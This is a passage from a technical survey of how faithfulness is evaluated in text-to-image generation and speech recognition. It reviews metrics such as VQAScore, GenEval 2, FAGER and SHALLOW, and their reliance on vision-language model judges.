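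The table gives results on a quarter of the collection. The correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 if a method ranks the pictures exactly as people do and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The ranges show results with different vision-language models.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Correct verdicts on single elements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.30 | – |
| TIFA | 0.29–0.43 | 62–65% |
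| VQAScore | 0.49 | – |
| PN-VQA | 0.48–0.57 | 66–68% |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 0.77 | 77% |

The last two methods are Han and colleagues' own. PN-VQA asks about each element twice, once whether the right answer is "yes" and once whether it is "no", and combines the two probabilities. This reduces the effect of a model's tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. FGA-BLIP2 is a vision-language model they trained on human ratings from the rest of the collection. Its lead over VQAScore shrank from 0.29 to between 0.01 and 0.07 on three other collections, so much of its advantage seems to come from having learned how this collection's raters judge pictures.

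The verdicts on single elements were poor. People marked roughly half of the elements as missing or wrong, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and TIFA was not much better. Better verdicts alone wouldn't be enough, because even when Han and colleagues averaged the human verdicts on the elements, the result had a correlation of only 0.73 with the human ratings of the whole picture. A simple average treats a missing main character and a slightly wrong background as equally serious, and FActScore has the same weakness.

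Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, avoided subjective ratings by counting errors. They assembled 165 sets, each with one prompt and 4 to 76 images. One prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit. Some of its images have no errors, some lack the fruit, some show a blue shirt, and some have both faults. A good metric should give lower scores as errors accumulate. It can score the missing fruit and the blue shirt in either order, since people may reasonably disagree about which is worse.

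CLIPScore did surprisingly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the error counts, compared with 0.78 for TIFA and 0.80 for DSG when both used GPT-4V, the strongest vision-language model in the test. On errors that generators had made by themselves, the correlations were 0.69 for CLIPScore, 0.70 for TIFA and 0.73 for DSG. CLIPScore was also better than either at giving clearly different scores to images with different errors, even though DSG with GPT-4V needs about a million times as much computation. The quality of the vision-language model mattered more than how the questions were organised. With Fuyu, a weak model, DSG's correlation fell to 0.30.

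These results are less at odds with Han and colleagues' than they seem, because Saxon and colleagues compared images for the same prompt, while Han and colleagues pooled images from a thousand prompts. CLIPScore may rank pictures of one scene correctly but give scores that aren't comparable between scenes. If so, it could help a user choose the best of four pictures, but not judge whether that picture is good enough. In *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers hadn't systematically measured how the choice of prompts, annotators and task affects such comparisons.

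### How an automatic judge goes out of date

An automated checker whose verdicts match people's when it is new may stop matching them as pictures change. GenEval, released in 2023, uses an object detector to find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. It calculates the objects' positions from the boxes and identifies their colours with CLIP. At release, its verdicts matched human ones for 83% of images, and for 91% of those on which the human annotators were unanimous.

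*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators and 23,226 human judgements. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is older than the test, GenEval marked 44.8% of pictures correct and people marked 42.5% correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, the figures were 75.4% and 93.1%. That error of 17.7 percentage points is much larger than the improvements of 2 or 3 points that papers about new generators usually report. GenEval also wrongly ranked a model called Bagel above Gemini, with a score of 78.8%, although people marked only 87.7% of Bagel's pictures correct.

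Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on older photographs and is no longer reliable on pictures from new generators. Some of GenEval's rules were also too rigid from the start. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 judged 190 (83.7%) of 227 pictures rejected by GenEval to be correct. This check covered only rejected pictures, so it couldn't find bad ones that GenEval had approved.

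The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 elements each, such as objects, colours, counts and relations. In human judgements of a sample, the best generator got 85.3% of the elements right, but only 35.8% of its pictures matched the whole prompt. Most of this gap arises because a single wrong element is enough for a picture to fail. If a generator gets each element right 85.3% of the time and its errors are independent, its pictures will match about 62% of three-element prompts and 20% of ten-element prompts, or about 38% of prompts overall.

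Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues' scoring method, uses one question per element and records the probability that the vision-language model assigns to the right answer. Suppose that, for the picture with the green sphere, the probability is 0.95 for seven questions and 0.10 for the one about the sphere's colour. The ordinary average is 0.84. The geometric mean, which is the eighth root of the eight values' product, is 0.72 because a single low value lowers it more. Kamath and colleagues use the ordinary average to estimate how many elements are right and the geometric mean to judge the whole picture.

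On GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean separated correct from faulty pictures with a ROC AUC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. However, ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6% on average, although people judged only 31.0% of them fully correct. Soft-TIFA is therefore better for comparing pictures than for estimating how many are right.

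Vision-language models go out of date too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the model Qwen, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version's scores agreed well with people's judgments of pictures from generators older than that version, but the agreement fell steadily for pictures from newer generators. Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy, possibly because a short question about one object is easier to answer when the kind of picture is unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that Soft-TIFA may lose more accuracy over a longer period.

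One precaution is to use a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from two unrelated vision-language models that answer the same questions. At least one model is wrong whenever they disagree. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but the models may share a weakness.

### Harder prompts in 2026

Simple prompts no longer separate the best generators. Ban and colleagues tested 11 leading systems on the prompts published with DSG and on a similar set called DPG-Bench, and nearly all scored above 0.9 out of 1 on both. Their test, Arena-T2I Hard, uses 310 prompts that people submitted between January and March 2026 to Arena, a public site where users vote on generated pictures. They chose very long prompts with many requirements, averaging about 430 words and 30 yes/no questions each. The score is the share of questions answered "yes"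 under the dependency rule. The table shows six of the 11 systems.

| Generator | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Rank in Arena's user votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.970 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 29 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 42 |

Even the best system missed about four out of 30 requirements. One prompt described a young woman with two pupils in each eye, along with her tattoo, earring, clothes and shoes. Gemini 3 Pro Image got the pupils wrong. The list doesn't include OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2, so the best score may now be higher.

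Popularity is a poor guide to faithfulness. Recraft V4 came 29th in the user votes but fourth on the checklist, probably because voters also care about how attractive a picture is. Training on people's preferences can make a generator less faithful. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise a score that predicts human preferences, the score rose by 33% but faithfulness fell by about 14%.

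The checklist's reliability depends on the judge's accuracy. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 pictures, and Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the 11 systems, matched 93.0% of the answers. At that rate, it would get about two answers wrong on a typical list of 30. If its errors are independent, it would get the whole list right about 11% of the time. These errors matter less when averaged over 310 prompts, but they are a serious problem for a user checking a single picture. The 100 pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a weaker generator than those in the ranking, so the judge's accuracy on the newer pictures could be different.

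The scores also depend on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no system moved more than one place in the ranking. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the figure of 0.855. Google made the winning generator, the original question-writing model and the judge. The test with GPT-5.4 makes it less likely that the questions favoured Google's generator, but the judge was the same in both cases.

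Short prompts can also make a test difficult. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses 411 prompts that average only 20 words and describe familiar objects. Each prompt tests about four of five skills: giving objects the right attributes, placing them correctly, showing the right action, drawing the right parts and making the whole scene consistent. A vision-language model scores each skill from 0 to 10 and gives a reason. The reasons help to locate faults, but a score of 6 rather than 7 is harder to verify than a "yes". Unlike Kasaei and Rohban, Qiao and colleagues count a missing object as a hallucination.

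The test was designed mainly for generators that draw a coarse version of the whole picture and then add finer detail, instead of removing noise. In these generators, a wrong action or layout at an early stage usually survived to the end because later stages sharpened it instead of correcting it.

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second language and a focus on writing inside pictures. Half of its 4,000 prompts are in Chinese and half in English, and in each language half ask for text, such as the words on a sign. Liang and colleagues warn that vision-language models often approve misspelt text. One likely reason is that the model has also been given the prompt, which contains the correct wording. They therefore also use optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text that can be compared directly with the requested words. To check the rest of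 a picture, they use one score that adds points for requirements the picture meets and another that deducts points for faults.

### Whether the verifier can see

All the question-based methods assume that the vision-language model can see what is in the picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some in pure text and others with an image. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising, and another asked for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. More time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text, presumably because reasoning can't restore a detail that the model misread.

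The models were also inconsistent. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four related questions correctly on all four tries. Asking again or changing the wording slightly can therefore change the verdict on a picture.

The 73% figure shows where the remaining errors are, not how often a model misreads an ordinary picture, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in different visual puzzles. Of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models, 53% were errors of perception, such as misjudging an object's size or which way it faced, and 5% were errors of logic. Most of the others involved things the picture only implied, such as an object hidden behind another.

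The best models now answer some kinds of question better than people do. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was right on 94.2% of questions about which objects in a real image were closer together or further left, while people were right on 87.2%. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, a current model can probably judge reliably whether the cube is to the left of the dogs.

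Counting is more of a concern. Kamath and colleagues found that generators are weak at it, so a good test should include it, but the test only works if the judge counts better than the generator. GenEval 2 prompts include no more than seven of any object. *DynEval* (2026) shows that the scorer trained on EvalMuse-40K has trouble with counting and with negation, as in "a street with no cars". Judges can also be too strict about actions, as Kamath and colleagues found when vision-language models judged verbs such as "chasing" more strictly than people did.

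### Vague and contradictory prompts

The prompt may be unclear, so even a perfect view of the picture would not settle every case. "To the left of two dogs" normally means the viewer's left, but if the dogs face the viewer, their own left is the viewer's right. People can also disagree about whether a dark orange cube is red. The program that writes the questions has to choose one reading, so the check may reject a picture that the user would have accepted.

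Test designers usually avoid this problem by choosing clear prompts. Kamath and colleagues built theirs from templates, partly to exclude sentences that no picture can clearly satisfy or violate, such as one in an older test about how the "complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate". Qiao and colleagues revised or removed prompts whose spatial or other relations had several reasonable interpretations. Clear prompts make the scores easier to interpret, but the scores may be too optimistic for the prompts people really write. Han and colleagues instead kept real prompts and let annotators mark those with no clear meaning.

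*LogicVal* (2026) goes furthest in removing ambiguity. It starts with logical rules about which objects may appear in each quarter of a scene and turns them into sentences. Some sets of rules are contradictory, and the correct response to these is an empty scene. Two people marked every object in 3,887 generated pictures, so a program could check from their records whether each picture obeyed the rules. This method gives a clear verdict even on an impossible request, but only for scenes made of a few simple shapes.

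There can also be two prompts, because many generators do better when a language model first expands the user's request into a longer description. With this step, the share of GenEval pictures from the generator FLUX.1-dev that people judged correct rose from 73.1% to 95.3%. Kamath and colleagues always compare the picture with the original prompt, since that is what the user asked for. If the expanded prompt adds a wooden floor and the picture has a stone one, the picture contradicts the expanded prompt but nothing in the user's request.

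## Checking what a picture shows beyond its prompt

A picture can match every word of its prompt and still be wrong. Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a molecule of ethanol" and gets a ball-and-stick model with three carbon atoms. Ethanol has two, along with six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The prompt doesn't give these numbers, so a checklist based on its words may check only whether the picture shows a molecule. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) tested this prompt with VQAScore, the method that uses one question about the whole prompt, and found that it scored wrong molecules higher than a correct one.

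### Implied facts, open details and unwanted additions

The prompt implies the number of atoms but leaves the background colour open, so the generator has to supply one. Adding a label that reads "methanol" would contradict the prompt, and adding a glass of whisky beside the molecule might go further than the user wanted.

It can be hard to tell an implied fact from an open detail. Lim, Ham and colleagues count something as a fact only if people can verify it objectively from what is visible, using reliable sources if necessary. A picture of a water molecule should therefore show two hydrogen atoms, one oxygen atom and a bent shape, but the oxygen can be blue because the red that chemists usually use is a convention. The facts also depend on the prompt's wording. A prompt for "three French bulldogs" requires the face and body of that breed, which "three dogs" does not. A picture of the Statue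 of Liberty in 1890 should show it as copper-brown instead of today's green, because the metal had not yet oxidised.

Another part of the picture can settle some details that the prompt leaves open. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of a man counting money in a car. The banknotes, the number plate and the side the steering wheel is on depend on the country, which the prompt doesn't name. If the generator adds Japanese street signs, the steering wheel should be on the right.

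### Questions from textbooks

Lim and colleagues built I-HallA to test for image hallucination under their factual definition, using facts from three science and two history textbooks. Ten graduate students collected 200 prompts, mostly captions, and the matching real figures. They then used five generators to make ten pictures for each prompt and kept the one from each generator that most clearly contradicted the facts. With the 200 real figures, this gave 1,200 pictures.

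GPT-4o compared each prompt with its real figure and with a faulty picture from DALL-E 3, and explained why the figure was right and the picture was wrong. The students corrected these explanations, and GPT-4o turned them into five multiple-choice questions per prompt, or 1,000 in all. To score a picture, GPT-4o looks at it and answers the questions. The score is the share of answers that match the key.

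Faulty pictures help reveal errors that the prompt's words would not suggest. When asked for comb-pattern pottery from 8000 BCE, DALL-E 3 drew a pot with a comb pattern but added small circles, which the real pottery lacks. The answer to "Is there a comb pattern?" would be "yes" for both the drawn pot and the real pottery, so I-HallA also includes questions about which features the object mostly shows.

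DALL-E 3 scored 0.66 in science and 0.67 in history. Four versions of Stable Diffusion scored 0.31 to 0.40 in science and 0.53 to 0.58 in history. These scores probably understate how well the generators usually do, since the students had chosen the worst of ten pictures.

The real textbook figures scored only 0.86 in science and 0.87 in history. Unless the textbooks are wrong, the shortfall must come from the questions or from GPT-4o's reading of the pictures. The shortfall matters more when judging a single picture. All five answers were correct for only 52% of the real science figures and 53% of the history ones, so a checker that required all five would reject nearly half of the textbook illustrations.

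Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and those of 53 people, but the comparison covered only ten pictures. It is evidence that GPT-4o read those pictures much as people did. It doesn't test whether the questions cover the right facts, because the people answered the same questions as GPT-4o.

### Gathering the facts first

I-HallA requires people to prepare every prompt. FAGER automates this preparation, so it can check new prompts. A language model first lists facts that the prompt implies. A vision-language model then lists what it sees in a reference image from an existing collection or an image search. Another step compares the two lists, adds missing facts and removes conventions and accidental details. The program turns each remaining fact into a question whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Does the molecule have two carbon atoms?"

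Finally, the vision-language model answers the questions from the generated picture. A "yes" is worth 1 point, a "no" 0 and an "unknown" 0.5, and the score is the average. With eight "yes" answers, one "no" and one "unknown", a picture would score 0.85. The "unknown" option means the model doesn't have to guess when something hides the relevant part of the picture.

Lim, Ham and colleagues tested FAGER by pairing real images with generated ones for the same prompts. They counted a method as correct if it scored the real image at least as high as the generated one.

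| Subject | Pairs | VQAScore | FAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (from I-HallA) | 99 | 37% | 73% |
| History (from I-HallA) | 99 | 53% | 83% |
| Commercial products | 50 | 38% | 82% |
| Culture | 30 | 47% | 97% |
| Single concepts | 100 | 37% | 87% |

VQAScore scored the generated image higher than the real photograph in most pairs on four of the five sets. A likely reason is that generators learn to match prompts, while real photographs can be cluttered or taken from an awkward angle.

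The size of FAGER's lead is less certain because the test counts ties as correct, so a method that gave every picture the same score would get 100%. This favors FAGER over VQAScore, because averages of a few yes/no answers tie often and VQAScore's probabilities rarely do. The reference images also come from the same collections as the real images in the test. If FAGER wrote its questions from the same images it scored, those images had an advantage. In a small comparison with human ratings, FAGER agreed on eight of ten product pairs and nine of ten culture pairs.

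FAGER can mark down a real photograph for not clearly showing something that is true of the place. In one such failure, it checked whether the station name visible in a photograph of Berlin's Alexanderplatz station included the word "Alexanderplatz". The photograph didn't show this clearly and scored 0.75, while a generated picture scored 1.00.

### How much evidence helps the generator

A program can also look up facts before a generator makes the picture. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ORIG, which searches the web for text and images, discards irrelevant results and decides whether to search again. It then writes a longer prompt and passes it to the generator with a few reference images. For a picture of two named robots shaking hands, for example, ORIG would need to find their relative heights as well as their appearance.

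The accompanying test, FIG-Eval, has 514 prompts about people, products, landmarks, events and six other kinds of subject. Annotators collected evidence for each prompt and wrote 4,093 true-or-false questions, which GPT-5 answered from the generated pictures. The table shows the share of questions that the pictures satisfied.

| Generator | Prompt alone | Prompt expanded from GPT-5's memory | ORIG with GPT-5 | Annotators' evidence |
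|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 19.0% | 31.5% | 39.7% | 74.5% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 32.1% | 40.4% | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 34.6% | 41.4% | 51.4% | 81.8% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because Tian and colleagues removed prompts that models could draw correctly without searching. The differences between columns are more informative. About half of ORIG's improvement came from a better prompt that needed no search, and searching added another 8 to 10 percentage points. ORIG found 75% of the facts in the annotators' evidence, but the Gemini model's pictures satisfied only 51% of the questions. A third round of searching found slightly more facts but made the pictures slightly worse, perhaps because the generator couldn't use so much detail.

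Even with the annotators' evidence, the pictures failed about a fifth of the questions. Some of these failures may be GPT-5's misreadings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores, but that correlation is between averages for whole classes of subject, not individual verdicts.

Newer image generators that can already search gain less from an added search program. In *Gen-Searcher*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a program and tested it on 630 prompts that require outside knowledge. It raised Qwen-Image's score from 15.0 to 31.5 out of 100, but Nano Banana Pro's only from 50.4 to 53.3. Nano Banana Pro could already search for text but not images, so it improved mainly in how things looked. A small part of the score is for beauty, and Nano Banana Pro drew the reference pictures, which may have favoured it.

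Putting the relevant facts in the prompt helps but doesn't prevent all errors. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 240 prompts to state those facts as visual instructions. The share of fully correct pictures rose from 27% to 41%, so most pictures still had at least one error.

### When an addition is an error

The methods so far check whether a picture shows the facts it should. Kasaei and Rohban call agreement with the prompt a "lower bound" because it establishes only that the requested things are present. The "upper bound" would measure what a generator adds because of its own biases. They use the word "hallucination" only for these additions, which they divide into objects, attributes and relations. For example, a generator may always draw a wedding cake as tall and white, or always put a dog on a leash when the prompt says only "a man and a dog".

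This complaint about checklists is useful, but the formal definitions are too broad. If a prompt names a set of objects O and the picture contains other objects O′, everything in O′ counts as a hallucination. Under this rule, a fence in a picture for the prompt "a horse" would be a hallucination. The rule for attributes is even harder to satisfy, because a horse in a colour picture must have some coat colour, and any colour goes beyond the prompt. Sometimes it would be a mistake to leave out an object the prompt doesn't name. As Hutchinson and colleagues point out, "a monkey cutting a cake" implies something to cut it with.

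Kasaei and Rohban concede that additions such as the leash are "not errors per se". Their examples mostly describe what a generator does "consistently" or "always", which is a fault in a set of pictures rather than in any one of them. A single picture of a male doctor is a reasonable response to "a doctor". But if a generator drew men and women equally often, only about one in a million sets of 20 doctors would be all male. A verifier that sees one picture at a time can't detect a bias toward male doctors.

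Checking a set of pictures also requires a reference, so someone has to decide whether the doctors should reflect the profession in a particular country, include equal numbers of men and women, or vary as widely as possible. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest either showing the user a diverse set or keeping the picture vague, such as by drawing a stick figure or a person facing away, but they don't specify which possibilities a diverse set should cover.

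For a single picture, an addition is clearly an error if it contradicts the prompt or a fact that the prompt implies. It can also be an error if it defeats the user's purpose. For example, a rider would defeat the purpose of a picture meant to show a horse's back. But a machine can't check for this second kind of error unless the user states the purpose.

### Things that the prompt mentions but does not request

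A generator can also go wrong by drawing something that the prompt mentions but does not ask it to show. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, call this over-realisation. Given a prompt for a coach "as fierce as a tiger", a generator put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. When the prompt described a man reading a letter from his mother, it drew the page with the words facing the viewer, so the man could not read them.

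The researchers wrote 698 prompts, each of which mentions something that is absent, exists only in a person's mind, is part of a comparison, or is hidden from view. Claude Opus 5 judged the pictures by answering yes/no questions about whether the thing appeared, whether the prompt called for it to appear in that way and, if not, whether it spoiled the scene. A tiger's head on the coach's body would be "disruptive", while the tiger on the emblem was "silent" because the scene still made sense. A tiger looming behind the coach on a stylised poster would be acceptable.

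The table shows the share of pictures with either kind of over-realisation for five of the eight generators.

| Generator | Absent | In the mind | Comparison | Hidden | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 53% | 32% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 61% | 51% | 69% | 43% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 56% | 41% | 95% | 49% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 73% | 39% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 89% | 62% | 89% | 73% |

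Coincidence doesn't explain these rates, because when Huang and colleagues replaced the word in question with a blank, the thing it named appeared in at most 9% of pictures for any generator and situation. But they deliberately chose difficult prompts. Outside the "absent" group, they kept a prompt only if at least one of three trial pictures had over-realised it.

They therefore also tested 397 prompts that real users had written, choosing them by wording alone. The average rates were 60% for absent things, 51% for things in the mind, 28% for comparisons and 80% for hidden things. GPT-Image-1.5's rate for absent things was 28%, up from 2% on the simple template prompts. However, only about 2% of a random sample of 10,000 user prompts contained one of the four situations.

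Prompt-based scores can make this fault harder to notice. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures from the same prompt and generator in which only one over-realised. CLIPScore, which compares a picture with its prompt as a whole, and two scores that predict human preferences rated that picture higher in 64% to 66% of pairs. VQAScore rated the correct picture higher in 95% of pairs about absent things, but in only 25% of pairs about comparisons. A checklist that treats every noun as a request would have the same weakness, because the answer to "Is there a tiger?" would be "yes" for the faulty picture.

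The judge was fairly reliable at telling whether a picture over-realised. Its agreement with human labels was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 between two people. It did worse on hidden things, at 0.60 compared with 0.79 between people. People also disagreed about what counts as a fault. The two annotators had no label in common for 21% of the 2,841 pictures, and in nearly half of those cases one saw over-realisation and the other saw a correct picture.

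### Two steps that can fail

Factual checks on pictures, like those on written answers, rely on knowledge of the world, but they also require reading the picture correctly. For example, a checker that uses a formula for ethanol with three carbon atoms instead of two will approve a picture of the wrong molecule. A checker with the right formula may make the same mistake if it miscounts the balls that represent the atoms.

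Yu and colleagues tested the reading step with questions and factual hints they had prepared in advance. On 480 pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the same answers as people to 94.5% of the questions. However, most details were correct, and the model caught only 80% of the errors. It caught 74% in a second run, and GPT-5.5 caught 69%. Both models missed errors even though the questions directed them to the right details.

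The task is much harder without such questions. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) altered one fact in each of 1,274 real images, for example by crediting an actor on the poster for a film the actor wasn't in. Models saw one image at a time, with no prompt or hint about what to check, and had to say whether it was real. The best model without a search tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged both versions correctly in 32% of the test pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. It accepted 95% of the real images but caught only 36% of the altered ones.

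Searching helped some models when they looked up the right detail. Chen and colleagues built a program that keeps a table of details to check, with separate entries for what the image shows and what the evidence says. Using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the program judged 18% of pairs correctly, compared with 8% for the model alone and 12% for the program without the table. Because the entries are separate, a person can see whether a wrong verdict came from a bad source or a misread picture.

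## Checking a transcript against a human record of what was said

When someone has already written down what a recording contains, a program can compare that reference transcript with the recogniser's output word by word. This avoids a problem with picture checkers, which can misread the picture. Few users have a reference transcript, so, like an answer key for a chatbot, it is mostly useful for testing. Even in a test, the comparison has to distinguish hallucinations from other errors, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the human record.

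### Word error rate

The standard comparison starts by lining up the two texts with as few edits as possible. An edit is a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). If S, D and I are the numbers of each, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

WER counts every edit equally, whatever it does to the meaning. Koudounas and colleagues tested the speech model Phi-4 on medical recordings. In one, the reference was "I can not rotate my neck" and the model wrote "I can rotate my neck". That is one deletion in six words, so the WER is only about 17%, but the meaning is reversed. In another, the reference was "I cant breathe" and the model wrote "I can not breathe". The meaning is the same, but the WER is 67% because there is one substitution ("can" for "cant") and one insertion ("not") against a reference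 of three words.

WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of software that cleans up noisy speech, reports word accuracy (1 − WER) as low as −2061% when Whisper got stuck in loops. That is a WER of 2161%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. A few such loops can dominate an average WER.

Recognisers with similar average error rates can also have very different faults. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven recognisers on English dictation. On speech recorded in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had a WER of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered speech, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's only to 8.8%. Almost all of the difference came from words that Zoom left out, which is a serious fault but not a hallucination.

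Counting only the insertions doesn't isolate hallucinations either. In a recording of a dinner party, someone said "o my god" and Whisper large-v3 wrote "thank you". The program counts this as two substitutions and one deletion, so an entirely invented transcript contains no insertions.

### Four scores in place of one

Koudounas and colleagues designed SHALLOW, a benchmark released in October 2025, to give more detail than WER. It compares a transcript with its reference and produces four scores, each from 0 to 1, where higher is worse.

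The lexical score is a weighted version of WER:

lexical = 0.5 × insertions + 0.3 × substitutions + 0.2 × deletions

To calculate each term, the program divides insertions by the number of words in the output, and substitutions and deletions by the number in the reference. The sentence about the neck has one deletion in six words, so its lexical score is 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.03. If every word in the output is an insertion, as when a recogniser produces a sentence from silent audio, the score is 1 unless the words are fillers such as "um".

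The phonetic score converts both texts into codes for roughly how they sound, then averages three measures of the distance between the codes. Koudounas and colleagues call this dimension "phonetic fabrications" and say it covers wrong words that sound like the right ones. But the score measures how different the two texts sound, so such words get a low score, and writing "cat" for "cut" scores 0.

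The morphological score covers grammar. It gives a weight of 0.4 to changes in how the words in a sentence relate to each other and 0.6 to errors that a grammar checker finds in the output. For example, "They sings together every mornings" scores 0.40.

The semantic score has a local part and a global part. For the local part, a language model converts single words, pairs of neighbouring words and groups of three into embeddings. The program then finds the closest match in the reference for each piece of the output. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the average similarities for pieces of one, two and three words, then

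local = 0.5 × (1 − C₁) + 0.3 × (1 − C₂) + 0.2 × (1 − C₃)

The global part compares whole sentences. It uses the similarity of their embeddings and a second measure called coherence. To calculate coherence, the program takes BERTScore, a measure of how closely the words of two texts match in meaning, and multiplies it by 1 if another model judges that the reference implies the output, by 0.5 if it finds no clear relation, and by 0 if it finds a contradiction. Then

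global = [(1 − similarity) + (1 − coherence)] / 2

semantic = 0.25 × local + 0.75 × global

Suppose the reference is "The big house is old" and the output is "The small house is new". The three local similarities are 0.94, 0.73 and 0.52, so the local part is about 0.21. The sentences have a similarity of 0.36 and a coherence of 0, so the global part is 0.82 and the semantic score is 0.67. A contradiction adds at least 0.375 to the score, however many words the sentences share. This is presumably why the sentence about the neck scores 0.61, while "I can not breathe" scores 0.11.

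### What SHALLOW's tests show

To test whether each score responds to the right kind of error, Koudounas and colleagues built 1,050 artificial pairs of sentences. GPT-4o wrote faulty versions of correct sentences, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The pairs fall into seven groups of 150: added content, similar-sounding words, bad grammar, single-word changes that alter the meaning, changes to the meaning of the whole sentence, several errors at once, and paraphrases with a high WER but the same meaning.

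The scores mostly behaved as intended. The lexical, morphological and semantic scores were highest for the errors they were designed to measure, and the phonetic score was lowest for similar-sounding words. The lexical score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with WER, so it added almost nothing on these pairs. The semantic score's correlation with WER was only 0.15. Replacing "They joined us for dinner" with the paraphrase "They came over to eat with us" gave a WER of 120% but a semantic score of 0.17. Replacing "painted" with "destroyed" in "He painted the fence" gave a WER of 25% and a semantic score of 0.66.

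These pairs are an easy test because GPT-4o wrote most of them to contain one clear type of error. Koudounas and colleagues then scored 12 speech models on ten collections of real recordings, including audiobooks, dinner parties, accented speech and children talking to a virtual tutor. The table shows the averages, with SHALLOW's scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | WER | Lexical | Phonetic | Morphological | Semantic |
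|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 6.2 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 14.4 |
| Parakeet | 12.5% | 5.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.8% | 5.2 | 16.3 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 13.5% | 6.9 | 20.5 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.2% | 6.7 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 14.7 |
| Canary | 14.3% | 5.4 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| Granite-Speech | 15.2% | 5.6 | 15.8 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 19.1% | 8.1 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 17.4 |
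| Qwen2-Audio | 22.0% | 7.1 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| MMS | 27.5% | 11.0 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 26.1 |
| HuBERT | 40.9% | 14.6 | 35.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| SALMONN | 99.9% | 13.6 | 27.9 | 16.5 | 23.2 |

Phi-4 has the lowest WER but ranks fifth on the lexical score and fourth on the semantic score. Whisper large-v3 and Canary have almost the same WER, but Whisper's lexical score is worse. These differences are small, though, and models with a high WER usually do badly on the other scores too.

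The exception is SALMONN, which has by far the highest WER but better semantic scores than MMS and HuBERT. Its average WER would fall to about 45% without one collection of TED talks, where its WER was 591%. In one talk, the speaker apologised to anyone who was getting queasy, but SALMONN wrote an introduction to a radio show about marijuana and the brain.

Koudounas and colleagues also found that the link between WER and their scores weakens as transcripts get worse. For WERs up to 30%, each score had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 with WER. When they raised the limit to 90%, the correlation was 0.28 for the phonetic score and −0.33 for the morphological score. The semantic score's correlation also became negative once the limit passed 70%. They conclude that WER is no longer a good indicator of the type of error when recognition is poor.

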